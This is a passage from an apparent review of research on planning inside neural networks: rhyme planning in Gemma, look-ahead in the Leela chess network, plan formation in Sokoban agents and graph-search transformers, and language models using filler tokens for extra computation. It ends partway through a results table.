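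Planning a particular word may need a larger model than planning a sound. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two Gemma models to end a line with "night" instead of "light", or the reverse. Both words fit the rhyme, so the steering vector had to specify the word and not only the sound. Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 per cent in Gemma2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma-3-27B. They suggest that the ability to plan specific words may emerge in larger models, which could explain why word features worked so well in Claude. But this experiment used one test prompt and two models from different generations.

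Parameter count does not predict whether a model has a newline site when comparing different model families, since a 9-billion-parameter model has one and a 70-billion-parameter model apparently does not. Claude 3.5 Haiku's newline site therefore does not indicate the model's undisclosed size.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan one task at a time, and only after they have exhausted simpler ways to reduce their errors. A larger model has room for more planning mechanisms, but it acquires those that help most in predicting its training text. This would explain why Qwen-3 14B can plan for the noun after "an" but seldom for a whole line of verse. It might also explain the result for Llama-3.1-70B. If the model already rhymes well by looking back at the last word, storing the rhyme at the newline as well would do little to reduce its errors.

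## Look-ahead in a chess-playing network

Chess offers a cleaner test of planning than verse does. Almost any line of poetry can lead to a rhyme, but a chess player who gives up a knight must have a reason several moves ahead, which a chess program can check. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for such future moves inside Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. In difficult positions, the network's choice of move depended on information about a move two turns later.

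The chess engine Leela uses its network to guide a search through possible continuations. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search, so it picked each move in one forward pass and any look-ahead had to happen in its activations.

### One token for each square

The network is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 768 numbers. Jenner and colleagues report 109 million parameters, while *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports about 95 million for the same network. Each of the 64 squares is one token. Attention runs in both directions, unlike in a language model, so every square can attend to every other.

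To score a move from square a to square b, the network uses only the final activations at those two squares:

score(a → b) = source(h_a) · target(h_b)

Here source and target are small networks that convert the activations into vectors, and the dot is the dot product of those vectors. Because the output is computed this way, Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

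The training data comes from games that the full engine plays against itself. In each position, the network learns to give each move a probability that matches its share of the search's visits. It therefore learns to predict in one pass what a search would find, but it could do this by recognising patterns on the board rather than by looking ahead. Without search, a slightly smaller Leela network has reached a rating above 2,600 in fast games on the website Lichess, which is far above most amateurs' ratings but below those of the best human players.

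### Selecting puzzles and changing the board

Most chess positions do not require look-ahead, so Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept those that seemed to need it. Each puzzle has one winning first move and a known best line of at least three moves, in which the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

The researchers discarded a puzzle if a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10 per cent probability to any of the player's moves. They kept only puzzles in which Leela gave each of those moves at least 50 per cent and the weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, so that the reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained. The results therefore describe Leela's play only in difficult positions that it solves and that have one clear best line.

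Activation patching requires a second version of each board. The researchers tried small changes, such as adding a pawn or moving one piece, and kept those that made Leela abandon the winning move but hardly affected the weak network. A change that put the moving piece under attack would usually affect both networks, so this procedure favours changes whose importance is harder to see.

### A knight sacrifice, move by move

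In one of the puzzles, White wins in three moves:

1. White moves a knight to g6.
2. Black has only one reply, which is to take the knight with a pawn.
3. White moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate.

The network receives only the starting position, in which the rook is still on d4. The changed board differs from the original at h6. Jenner and colleagues copied activations from the changed board into the run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time. In an early layer, patching h6 had the largest effect on the probability of the knight move. In the middle layers, patching h4, where the rook will land two moves later, had the largest effect. In the late layers, it was g6, where the knight lands.

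The same sequence appears in the averages over all the puzzles. The researchers measured effects in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. Patching the third move's destination square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, the largest effect among the 61 squares other than the changed square and the destinations of the first and third moves averaged 0.55, even though picking the largest raises this figure.

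The square of the opponent's reply was not as important. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

### How later moves influence the first

A move's score depends only on the final activations at that move's own squares, so attention has to carry the information from the third move's square to the first move's square. When Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. It often attends from the first move's destination to the third move's destination, which carries information from the third move back to the first.

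An attention head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the weight between those two squares to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads seem to compute the consequences of a future move. Jenner and colleagues found 78 of 360 heads whose attention follows the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could compute what the rook would attack from its new square. The researchers blocked these heads from carrying information from that square to any square except the one the rook started on. They used only puzzles longer than three moves, where the third move still had consequences to compute. The log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles.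 Blocking heads for other types of piece, or blocking a random square, made little difference.

The researchers also trained a probe to find the third move. It takes the activation at the first move's destination, t₁, and compares it with the activation at every square y:

P(third move lands on y) = softmax over y of (h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c)

Training sets the matrices U and V and the constant c. A similar probe then finds the square the piece moves from. After layer 12, the first probe identified the destination in 92 per cent of held-out puzzles. Probes trained on a network with random weights reached only 15 per cent, so the probe was not computing the move by itself. However, the score depends on which puzzles were selected, because a probe could not reliably predict the third move if the opponent had several good replies.

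The evidence is also strongest for sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent before selection. This is usually because the opponent takes a sacrificed piece. In the other puzzles, all the effects were weaker, and the weight in L12H12 that links the first and third moves mattered less than the rest of that head's weights.

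### Longer lines and alternative moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied the same methods to longer lines in the same network. He reports that it processes information up to seven moves ahead. This again counts both sides' moves, so the seventh move is the player's fourth.

The evidence is weaker for later moves. Patching the destination of the fifth move had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle, but the effect for the seventh was small. A probe for the seventh move did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Cruz considers the seventh move close to the network's limit.

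The effects also depended on where the moves in the line landed. They were strong when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player's next move landed elsewhere, but weak when the player's next move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to. This pattern held for the third and fifth moves, and to some extent for the seventh. The head L12H12 contributed for all three moves, so the network seems to reuse part of its mechanism at different points in a line. In positions without a forthcoming checkmate, a neighbouring head, L12H17, was more active.

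Probes could also find the opponent's future moves, but patching the squares of those moves had no strong direct effect, so it is unclear whether the network uses this information.

Jenner and colleagues studied only one line per puzzle. Cruz tested whether the network considers several by looking for positions in which it gave at least 30 per cent probability to each of two first moves, with a clear continuation after each. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles met all his conditions. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. The third move in each line therefore seems to make the network favour that line's first move. L12H12 appeared to process the two lines separately, with little attention between them.

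These results are less secure than those for single lines, because each group of puzzles in the published patching results contains only 36 to 111 positions. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method, which breaks Leela's attention and MLP layers into interpretable features, and also reports that Leela reasons in parallel.

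### Winning moves that the network drops

Even when look-ahead finds the winning move, the network may play a different move. Sandmann and colleagues adapted the logit lens to Leela's architecture to see which move it ranks highest after each layer. In some puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. They call these puzzles "forgotten", although the network loses the solution between layers of a single forward pass, not during training.

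In one forgotten puzzle, a queen capture on f1 starts a forced checkmate. The table shows the probability of that move and of the quiet queen move to c8 that the network finally selects.

| Move | After layer 0 | After layer 11 | After layer 12 | After layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 | 46% | 60% | 88% | 31% | 6% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.07% | 2% | 37% |

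The network already ranks the winning move first after the first layer, which is too early for much look-ahead. Early layers tend to favour captures, and 78 per cent of the correct moves in the forgotten puzzles are captures. The early layers may therefore find the correct move through a crude preference for captures that happens to be right.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on 8,648 forgotten puzzles to test whether look-ahead was also present in them. The destination of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and probes identified it in up to 79 per cent of cases, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. In the queen example, removing one attention weight in L12H12 reduced the winning move's final probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. The researchers also removed this weight in forgotten puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct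 move still ranked first just before the last layer. The correct move lost first place in 30 per cent of these puzzles. Look-ahead contributes to the correct answer, but other mechanisms often support the same move.

The late layers seem to bias the network toward safe play. In the forgotten puzzles, 87 per cent of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent of cases the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues steered the activations after layer 13 to make the network put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

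With steering, the network also solved 34 per cent of the puzzles in a general test set that it had not solved at any layer, so steering does more than restore solutions that the last layers had overridden. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so making the network bolder should help with many of them. But steering in random directions helped much less, which supports the claim that a preference for safety causes many of the errors.

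To check whether the training objective favours the safer move, the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93 per cent of the search's visits went to the correct move. The network's preference for safer moves probably helps in ordinary games and carries over to rare positions where the safer move is wrong.

### Is it search?

A chess program that searches generates several lines of play, evaluates the position each one reaches and compares the results. Leela's network could represent future moves without doing this. It trained on a huge number of games, so it may recognise an arrangement of pieces in which a knight sacrifice usually leads to mate by the rook, and activate the squares for the whole sequence at once. A probe could then read the rook's destination, and patching the activations at that square could lower the probability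 the network gives the knight move. Cruz says he cannot tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

The experiments rule out a simple version of pattern matching in which the network links the current board directly to a first move without representing later ones. The piece-movement heads suggest that the network also works out some consequences of a future move, and the experiments with two lines provide limited evidence that it compares lines. But nobody has shown that it evaluates the position at the end of each line and chooses its move on that basis.

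The network's look-ahead is probably not a simple move-by-move calculation. A program that worked backwards one move at a time would use the fifth move to assess the third, and then the third to assess the first. In some puzzles, however, head L12H12 carries information from the fifth move's square to the squares of both the third and the first. A head makes all its transfers at the same time, so the transfer to the first move's square cannot wait for the result of the transfer to the third. Earlier layers could still do some of the work in sequence.

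A more decisive experiment would change the network's internal assessment of how one line ends without changing which moves it represents. If the network searches, it should switch to the best remaining line, and switch back if that line also came to look bad. Researchers could also test whether the activations represent the board as it would be after the first two moves, with the captured knight gone and the pawn on its new square.

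Cruz suggests testing unfamiliar positions or chess with slightly different rules. Success in positions unlike any in the training data would be evidence that the network uses a general procedure. Failure under new rules would be harder to interpret, because a network that searches using the old rules would also fail.

### What is known about network size

Leela represents moves several turns ahead with about as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2, in which Wu and colleagues found that preparation for later tokens contributed little. A network therefore doesn't need billions of parameters to do this, at least when its training targets come from a search.

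No comparison shows how large a chess network must be to look ahead, or when in training look-ahead appears. Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and Sandmann and colleagues all ran their look-ahead experiments on the same network. A weaker network with 390,000 parameters was used only to select puzzles and altered board positions. It fails the puzzles because the researchers selected them that way, and they did not look for future moves in its activations. It also has a different architecture, so a difference between the two networks could not be attributed to size alone.

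Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in six Leela networks, which have 10 or 15 layers and residual streams of 256 to 768 numbers. The smaller networks may therefore have similar late-layer preferences, but these results do not show whether those networks look ahead.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) compares skill settings within one eight-layer network, Maia, which also plays without search. At higher settings, the attention layers that matter most for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, are deeper in the network. Because the weights are the same at every setting, this shows that stronger play can use later layers, but it doesn't show that larger networks look further ahead. A network could also recognise a fork as a pattern, without considering any later move.

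## Planning in small networks trained on Sokoban and graph search

Researchers have traced planning in more detail in networks roughly a hundredth the size of Leela's. One plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and others find routes through graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. Because these networks are so small, researchers can sometimes explain how a plan forms as well as where the network stores it.

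### A recurrent agent for a box-pushing puzzle

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The standard levels in this research have four boxes and an 8-by-8 playing area. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to finish.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. The agent received rewards for placing boxes and finishing the level, and a small penalty for each step. It had no built-in model of the game and no search procedure.

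Their most successful design was the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Unlike a transformer, it keeps a set of numbers for every square of the board as its memory, and each layer updates a square mainly from that square and its neighbours. It is also recurrent, which means that it reuses the same layers and carries its memory from one move to the next. At move t, the main version computes:

s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)

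Here i_t is the encoded board, s is the memory and f is a stack of three layers. Each run of the stack is a tick. The agent runs three ticks per move, which gives it nine layers of serial computation, and it can continue that computation on the next move.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, expecting a planning agent to solve unfamiliar levels, learn from limited data and benefit from extra time. After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99 per cent of new levels, compared with 96 per cent for a large network without recurrence and 84 per cent for an agent designed to simulate future moves. When they made the DRC stand still for up to ten steps at the start, its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5 per cent.

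Within this small range of sizes, the larger network generalized better. When the researchers trained the agent on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. The difference was 33.5 points for a version with one layer and one tick.

Performance depended on more than serial depth. One layer run nine times did worse than three layers run three times, although both give nine layers of computation. A recurrent network without a separate memory for each square solved only 74 per cent of levels, so the DRC's success is partly due to its memory being laid out like the board.

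### Reading the agent's plan

An agent with good rules of thumb might also benefit from extra time, so behaviour alone could not settle whether the DRC plans. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in the activations of a DRC with three layers and three ticks. They trained probes to read two concepts at each square:

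- Box push direction: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".
- Agent approach direction: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".

The correct labels depend on what the agent does later. Each probe has only 160 parameters and reads the 32 numbers that one layer stores for a single square. The probes did far better than similar probes given the board itself, so the probes themselves were probably not computing the solution. Adding the neighbouring squares' activations hardly improved the results. Like Leela, the DRC seems to store information about a future move on the squares that the move involves.

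The decoded directions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew over successive ticks, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with several growing at once. In some levels, the agent first represented a short route that would not work and then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, the probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately over the 15 extra ticks.

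To test whether the agent uses this plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They changed the activations g at selected squares by adding a probe's direction w for the class k that they wanted:

g′ = g + w_k

They added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Interventions on the agent's own path succeeded in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28 to 34 per cent for random vectors of similar size. Interventions on a box's path succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random vectors. Because random vectors sometimes worked too, the success rates alone overstate the plan's influence, but the differences are large.

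In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a more demanding test on hard standard levels. Their box probe predicted more than 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps in advance. Changing the represented direction of a box changed the agent's action as intended in 49 per cent of cases. This rose to 82.5 per cent when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. In many of the failures, the intended push would have trapped the box, and the agent avoided it. When the researchers stopped intervening, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

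Bush and colleagues also tested the agent after every million training steps for the first 50 million. The agent started to benefit reliably from extra time at about the stage when the probes could first read its plan well. This is weaker evidence than the interventions, since many abilities improve together during training.

### Pausing to compute

The DRC sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that this pacing gives the agent time to improve its plan. In the medium-difficulty levels they recorded 13,702 such cycles, most of which began within the first five steps.

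The agent's plan had a probe score of 51 per cent at the start of a cycle, compared with 68 per cent at comparable moments outside cycles. It then improved about 60 per cent faster per step than outside cycles. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75 per cent of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced individual cycles with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then followed its original course for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels.

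The agent in these experiments could not choose to stand still. When the researchers trained new agents that could wait, and gave waiting a smaller penalty than moving, the agents replaced much of their pacing with waiting. The total time they spent pacing and waiting stayed roughly constant.

Extra computation seems to prevent hasty moves. On levels that the agent could solve only with six extra computation steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. But performance fell slightly beyond 16 computation steps.

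### How the weights extend a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later studied the same network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and explained much of how it builds the plan. They found that a probe is often unnecessary because many of the numbers stored at each square, called channels, directly represent a future movement in one direction. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box to the right when it reaches that square.

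The network constructs a route as follows:

1. It activates path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. Its weights copy this activity from square to square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Other weights allow the route to turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked route and removes it.
4. Where two routes conflict, the more active one suppresses the other.

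When the researchers erased the stored values of 59 path channels, so that the network had to recompute them from the current board, the success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing the same number of randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent. The path channels therefore hold most of the long-term plan.

In a level with two equally good routes, the network's activations represented both until one suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the weights connecting the two directions, both routes remained active. Four other networks with the same design but different random starting points had similar mechanisms.

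These results are closer to search than anything researchers have found in Leela. The 2024 study had found no representation of each plan's value and concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. The 2025 results show that alternative routes do compete, but not on value in the usual sense. The network tends to choose the route that connects to the target first, which is usually the shortest, without representing the cost of each step. The researchers used this tendency to make the network take the longer of two routes.

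They describe the agent as a mesa-optimiser, a network that learns to pursue a goal through its own internal optimisation. This is reasonable if building and selecting routes counts as optimisation, though the agent's goal is narrow and close to the one it was trained on.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

Unlike an ordinary language model, the DRC is recurrent. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studied a more familiar design, a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters. The model's prompt lists the edges of a tree with 16 nodes, followed by a goal and the root, and the model has to write the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7 per cent of new trees.

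Suppose the tree contains the links R→A, R→B, B→C, B→D and D→G, with R as the root and G as the goal. To choose B as the first step, the model works backward:

1. The first layer joins the two ends of each link at one token position and copies G to the last position of the prompt.
2. The second layer finds the link that ends in G and retrieves D.
3. The third layer finds the link that ends in D and retrieves B.
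4. The fourth layer finds the link that ends in B and retrieves R, so B must be the first step.

This lets the six-layer model climb as many as five links in one forward pass. Brinkmann and colleagues tested the account by replacing the output of one attention head with its output from another tree. Both trees had the same point at the relevant distance above the goal, so the replacement should make no difference if the account was correct. The model kept close to 100 per cent of its performance on paths of up to five links.

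For longer paths, the model uses positions whose tokens carry no useful information or whose information it has already copied elsewhere. It climbs parts of the tree from several of these positions in parallel, then joins them at the last position. Patching these positions had no effect on paths of up to four links and little effect at five, but a significant effect on longer ones. As a fallback, the model also favours points directly below the current one that have further points below them.

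This task resembles the star-graph task, which transformers trained on correct prefixes failed to learn. The trees may be easier to learn because the path can branch at several points, including some close to the goal, whereas a star graph branches only at the start. A choice one or two links from the goal lets the model learn short backward steps, which it can extend to longer paths. Brinkmann and colleagues did not test this explanation.

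As with the star graph, the task is much easier if the model writes the route from goal to root. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that a single layer is enough in that case.

### Why larger models did not solve larger graphs

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov and colleagues, 2024), the model receives a graph with one-way links, a start and a goal, and must output the next point on a route between them. The difficulty depends on the look-ahead, roughly the number of steps the model must search to tell the correct route from the others.

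Performance depended heavily on the training data. In graphs generated by a simple random procedure, the required look-ahead was usually only one or two steps, and a six-layer transformer trained on them did poorly even at five steps. The researchers designed a "balanced" training set in which every look-ahead distance was equally common and simple shortcuts did not work. A model trained on 883 million balanced examples was almost perfect on new graphs of every type tested. When the balanced training set included look-aheads of only up to 12 steps, the model could also handle 13 and 14, but no more.

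The trained model searches from every point in the graph at once. The token position for each point stores the set of points reachable from it, or the set of points from which it can be reached. Attention merges these sets, so each layer can double the distance covered, as in the doubling method for chains of facts in a prompt. However, the model did not always make the largest merge available.

To study larger graphs, Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models from 14 random initializations for each graph size. As the graphs grew, the share of models that learned even the training examples fell close to zero. Eight layers could in principle search 256 steps ahead if each layer doubled the distance covered, so a lack of layers was probably not the obstacle for graphs with a few dozen nodes.

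The researchers then kept the graphs at 31 points and made the models wider. Larger models reached an early plateau in training sooner, but size had no clear relation to how much training they needed to find the full solution. The same was true of decoder-only models, the type used for most language models. Extra width therefore did not help models find the full solution at these sizes, but the experiments are weaker evidence about extra depth.

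Writing out the search did not remove the difficulty either. The researchers trained models to do depth-first search, which follows one route until it has to turn back, by predicting each visited point. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tried, but the models still struggled as graphs grew. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn, but not less computation.

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also finds that the choice of training graphs matters. The paper proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell whether two points are connected if any two connected points in the graph have a path of at most 3ᴸ steps between them. The model learns this general method from training graphs within the limit, but graphs beyond it lead the model to learn a shortcut based on how many links each point has.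 Ordinary transformers also learned the exact method when the researchers left out graphs whose paths were too long.

The shape of the graph can matter too. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), transformers became nearly perfect at this kind of task on grids but failed to generalise on sets of separate chains.

### From narrow networks to language models

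Small networks can learn to plan in their activations. If frontier language models have a similar architecture and training puts similar pressure on them to plan, they probably plan in their activations too. The table shows how the small networks differ on the points that matter for this argument.

| Network | Training data | Training target | How information moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | Chess games against itself | The moves a search prefers | Between all squares, through 15 layers |
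| DRC | About 900,000 Sokoban levels | Reward for solving the level | Mainly between neighbouring squares, with memory between moves |
| Tree transformer | 150,000 trees | The correct path | From earlier tokens to later ones, through 6 layers |
| Graph-search transformer | 883 million graphs | The next point on a route | Between all tokens, through 6 layers |

The premise that small networks can learn the mechanism has the best support. Interventions show that the DRC and the tree transformer use their internal routes, and that Leela uses information about future moves. Leela is particularly useful here because its developers built it to win at chess, and Jenner and colleagues contrast it with networks that researchers train on a simple task to study them. But each of these networks uses all its parameters for one kind of problem, while a language model has to share its parameters among many.

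The premise about training pressure is weaker. Chess, Sokoban and the balanced graphs all provide many problems that a model will fail if it ignores later steps. Ordinary text is probably more like the simple random graphs, where a model can usually do well by looking one or two steps ahead. GPT-2 benefits only slightly from preparing for later tokens, which fits this view.

Language models trained with reinforcement learning are more comparable to the Sokoban agents, since they too may earn reward only by completing a long task. Bush and colleagues draw a connection to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to correct its own written reasoning largely through reinforcement learning. But the DRC can store a plan only in its activations, whereas a language model can also write its plan down, so similar training pressure could improve its chain of thought without producing much hidden planning.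 The closest equivalent of the DRC's pacing may be a language model writing more text before it commits to an answer.

These networks differ in architecture from large language models, which limits the comparison. The DRC can feed the output of its last layer back into its first without producing a token, which an ordinary transformer cannot do. Recurrence may not be essential for planning, since both groups studying the DRC also report evidence of plans in a Sokoban network that isn't recurrent. Leela and the main graph-search models are transformers, but their attention runs in both directions. The tree transformer is the closest match because it reads from left to right and predicts one token at a time, but Brinkmann and colleagues say it is unclear whether large language models trained on ordinary text use similar mechanisms.

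These studies are therefore existence proofs that neural networks can learn more than shallow rules of thumb and can plan without a built-in search procedure. To be testable, a prediction about a frontier model would have to specify the task and the mechanism. For example, if a language model finds routes as the tree transformer does, successive layers should retrieve successive points above the goal, and replacing one of these points should change the route.

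A large network may lack a mechanism that a much smaller one can learn. The tree transformer, with 1.2 million parameters, could trace five links. But when Detkov and colleagues asked some of the largest open language models for a node exactly two steps away in a random graph, the models usually failed. The tasks differ, but the large models had far more layers than two steps should need. Their training probably did little to reward learning the method.

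Failures in small networks are equally uncertain evidence about larger ones. Saparov and colleagues conclude that scaling up transformers alone will not give them robust search abilities, but they accept that much larger models might acquire them. Rhyme planning in Gemma 3 supports this caution, since only the largest model has a planning site at the newline.

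## Filler tokens as extra computation, and which models can use them

On the longest paths, the tree transformer did part of its computation at positions whose tokens carried no useful information. Some language models can do something similar. They answer more accurately when a user puts a row of dots, or the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer.

The filler is the same for every question, but each dot adds a position that can attend to the whole question. The answer position can then attend to the results. Without filler, only the last few positions of the prompt can attend to the whole question, because no position can attend to later ones.

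Filler dots let a model do more computation in parallel, but they add no serial steps. Unlike a written step of reasoning, a dot cannot carry a result back to the first layer, because the token is the same whatever the model computed.

### A problem that dots can solve

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested this idea on a problem called 3SUM. The model receives a list of numbers and has to say whether any three of them add up to zero. It adds each digit separately and ignores anything carried, so 1 + 7 + 2 counts as 0:

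x_i + x_j + x_k = 0 (mod 10, digit by digit)

Take the list A = 01, B = 10, C = 73, D = 27. The first digits of B, C and D add up to 10, and so do their second digits, so the answer is yes. Four numbers make six pairs, and a transformer can give each pair its own dot:

| Dot | Pair | Sum | Number needed to reach 00 | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A + B | 11 | 99 | No |
| 2 | A + C | 74 | 36 | No |
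| 3 | A + D | 28 | 82 | No |
| 4 | B + C | 83 | 27 | Yes, D |
| 5 | B + D | 37 | 73 | Yes, C |
| 6 | C + D | 90 | 10 | Yes, B |

Each dot computes the sum of its pair in one layer and searches for the missing third number in the next. The answer position then checks whether any dot found a match. A longer list needs more dots but no more layers. With 12 numbers, there are 66 pairs to check, compared with 220 combinations of three.

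Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on 10 million such problems. With filler, it scored 100 per cent on lists of 12 numbers. Without filler, it scored 66 per cent, which the researchers describe as near random, even though they trained it for five times as long. It did not need filler for lists of six numbers.

The researchers tested whether the dots contributed to the computation by freezing everything in a trained model except its last attention layer, then retraining that layer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98 per cent with 60 per cent of them. On a version of the problem simple enough to solve without filler, 2 per cent of the dots were enough.

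The model may have failed without filler partly because training did not find a solution. Pfau and colleagues cite a theoretical estimate that a transformer with 10 million parameters could solve 3SUM in one pass for lists of up to 10,000 numbers. They consider the estimate unrealistic, since their own larger model struggled with lists of 12.

### What filler cannot add

Complexity theorists have shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of a fixed depth can solve these problems, provided that the size of the circuit grows no faster than a polynomial in n, the length of the input. Filler makes the equivalent circuit larger but no deeper. If the number of filler tokens is itself a polynomial in n, the size remains polynomial:

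poly(poly(n)) = poly(n)

A model with filler therefore stays within TC⁰. Pfau and colleagues' example of a problem outside this class is working out the combined effect of a series of rearrangements. Following a ball through many cup swaps is one such problem. A long enough chain of thought can solve these problems because the model can write down where the ball is after each swap.

Filler probably does help with problems inside TC⁰ that involve several nested choices. 3SUM has three, since the model has to choose three numbers that sum to zero. With suitable information about token positions, a transformer can handle k nested choices among n items by using nᵏ filler tokens, one for each combination. Three choices among 100 items would take a million tokens, so this method soon becomes impractical. 3SUM needs only about n² filler tokens because the model can use attention to make the third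 choice.

### Why small models needed special training

The small transformer learned to use dots only when its training data included examples of how to divide up the problem. Half of the training examples contained dots, and the other half contained a chain of thought that listed the sums of all the pairs in a fixed order. When the transformer was trained only on examples with dots, its accuracy stayed at about 71 per cent in all three runs, no better than without filler.

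Pfau and colleagues also tried chains of thought in which later steps depended on the results of earlier ones. With these chains, the model did not benefit from dots in eight of nine runs. Human reasoning usually has this form, so they thought the language models of the time were unlikely to have learned to use filler.

Earlier tests of such models had found no benefit. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced a 175-billion-parameter model's chain of thought with rows of dots on eight multiple-choice tests. Accuracy did not rise on any test and fell slightly on some. Kshitij Sachan reported in the post *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (2023) that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did not benefit either.

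Filler had little room to help on most of the eight tests. On seven of them, even a written chain of thought raised accuracy by less than 5 percentage points or lowered it, and on one set of easy science questions the model was already right 96 per cent of the time. On the eighth, a set of algebra word problems, written reasoning raised accuracy from 28 to 43 per cent and dots had no effect. But algebra problems often require steps done in sequence, which dots cannot provide.

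*Think before you speak* (2023), by Sachin Goyal and colleagues, added filler to pretraining by inserting a special pause token at random places in the training text. The researchers did not score the model on predicting the pauses, so it learned to predict ordinary words with extra positions available. According to a later summary by Brauer and colleagues, pretraining with pauses improved results on a range of benchmarks, while adding them only during fine-tuning gave mixed results.

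### Gains in models with no filler training

Newer models can use filler without such preparation. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, a 2025 Redwood Research post, Ryan Greenblatt made models answer fairly easy competition mathematics problems immediately. Filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45 to 51 per cent, and repeating the problem many times had a similar effect.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked for the same effect in open models, whose activations they could examine. They cite Gemini 3 Pro's improvement on three-hop questions as an earlier case in a closed model. Their two main models are DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (1 trillion). The table shows the percentage of correct answers without filler and with a good amount of it.

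| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54 → 72 | Not reported |
| Two facts added | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Letter of a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | If bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21, what is 2cad − 29? | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

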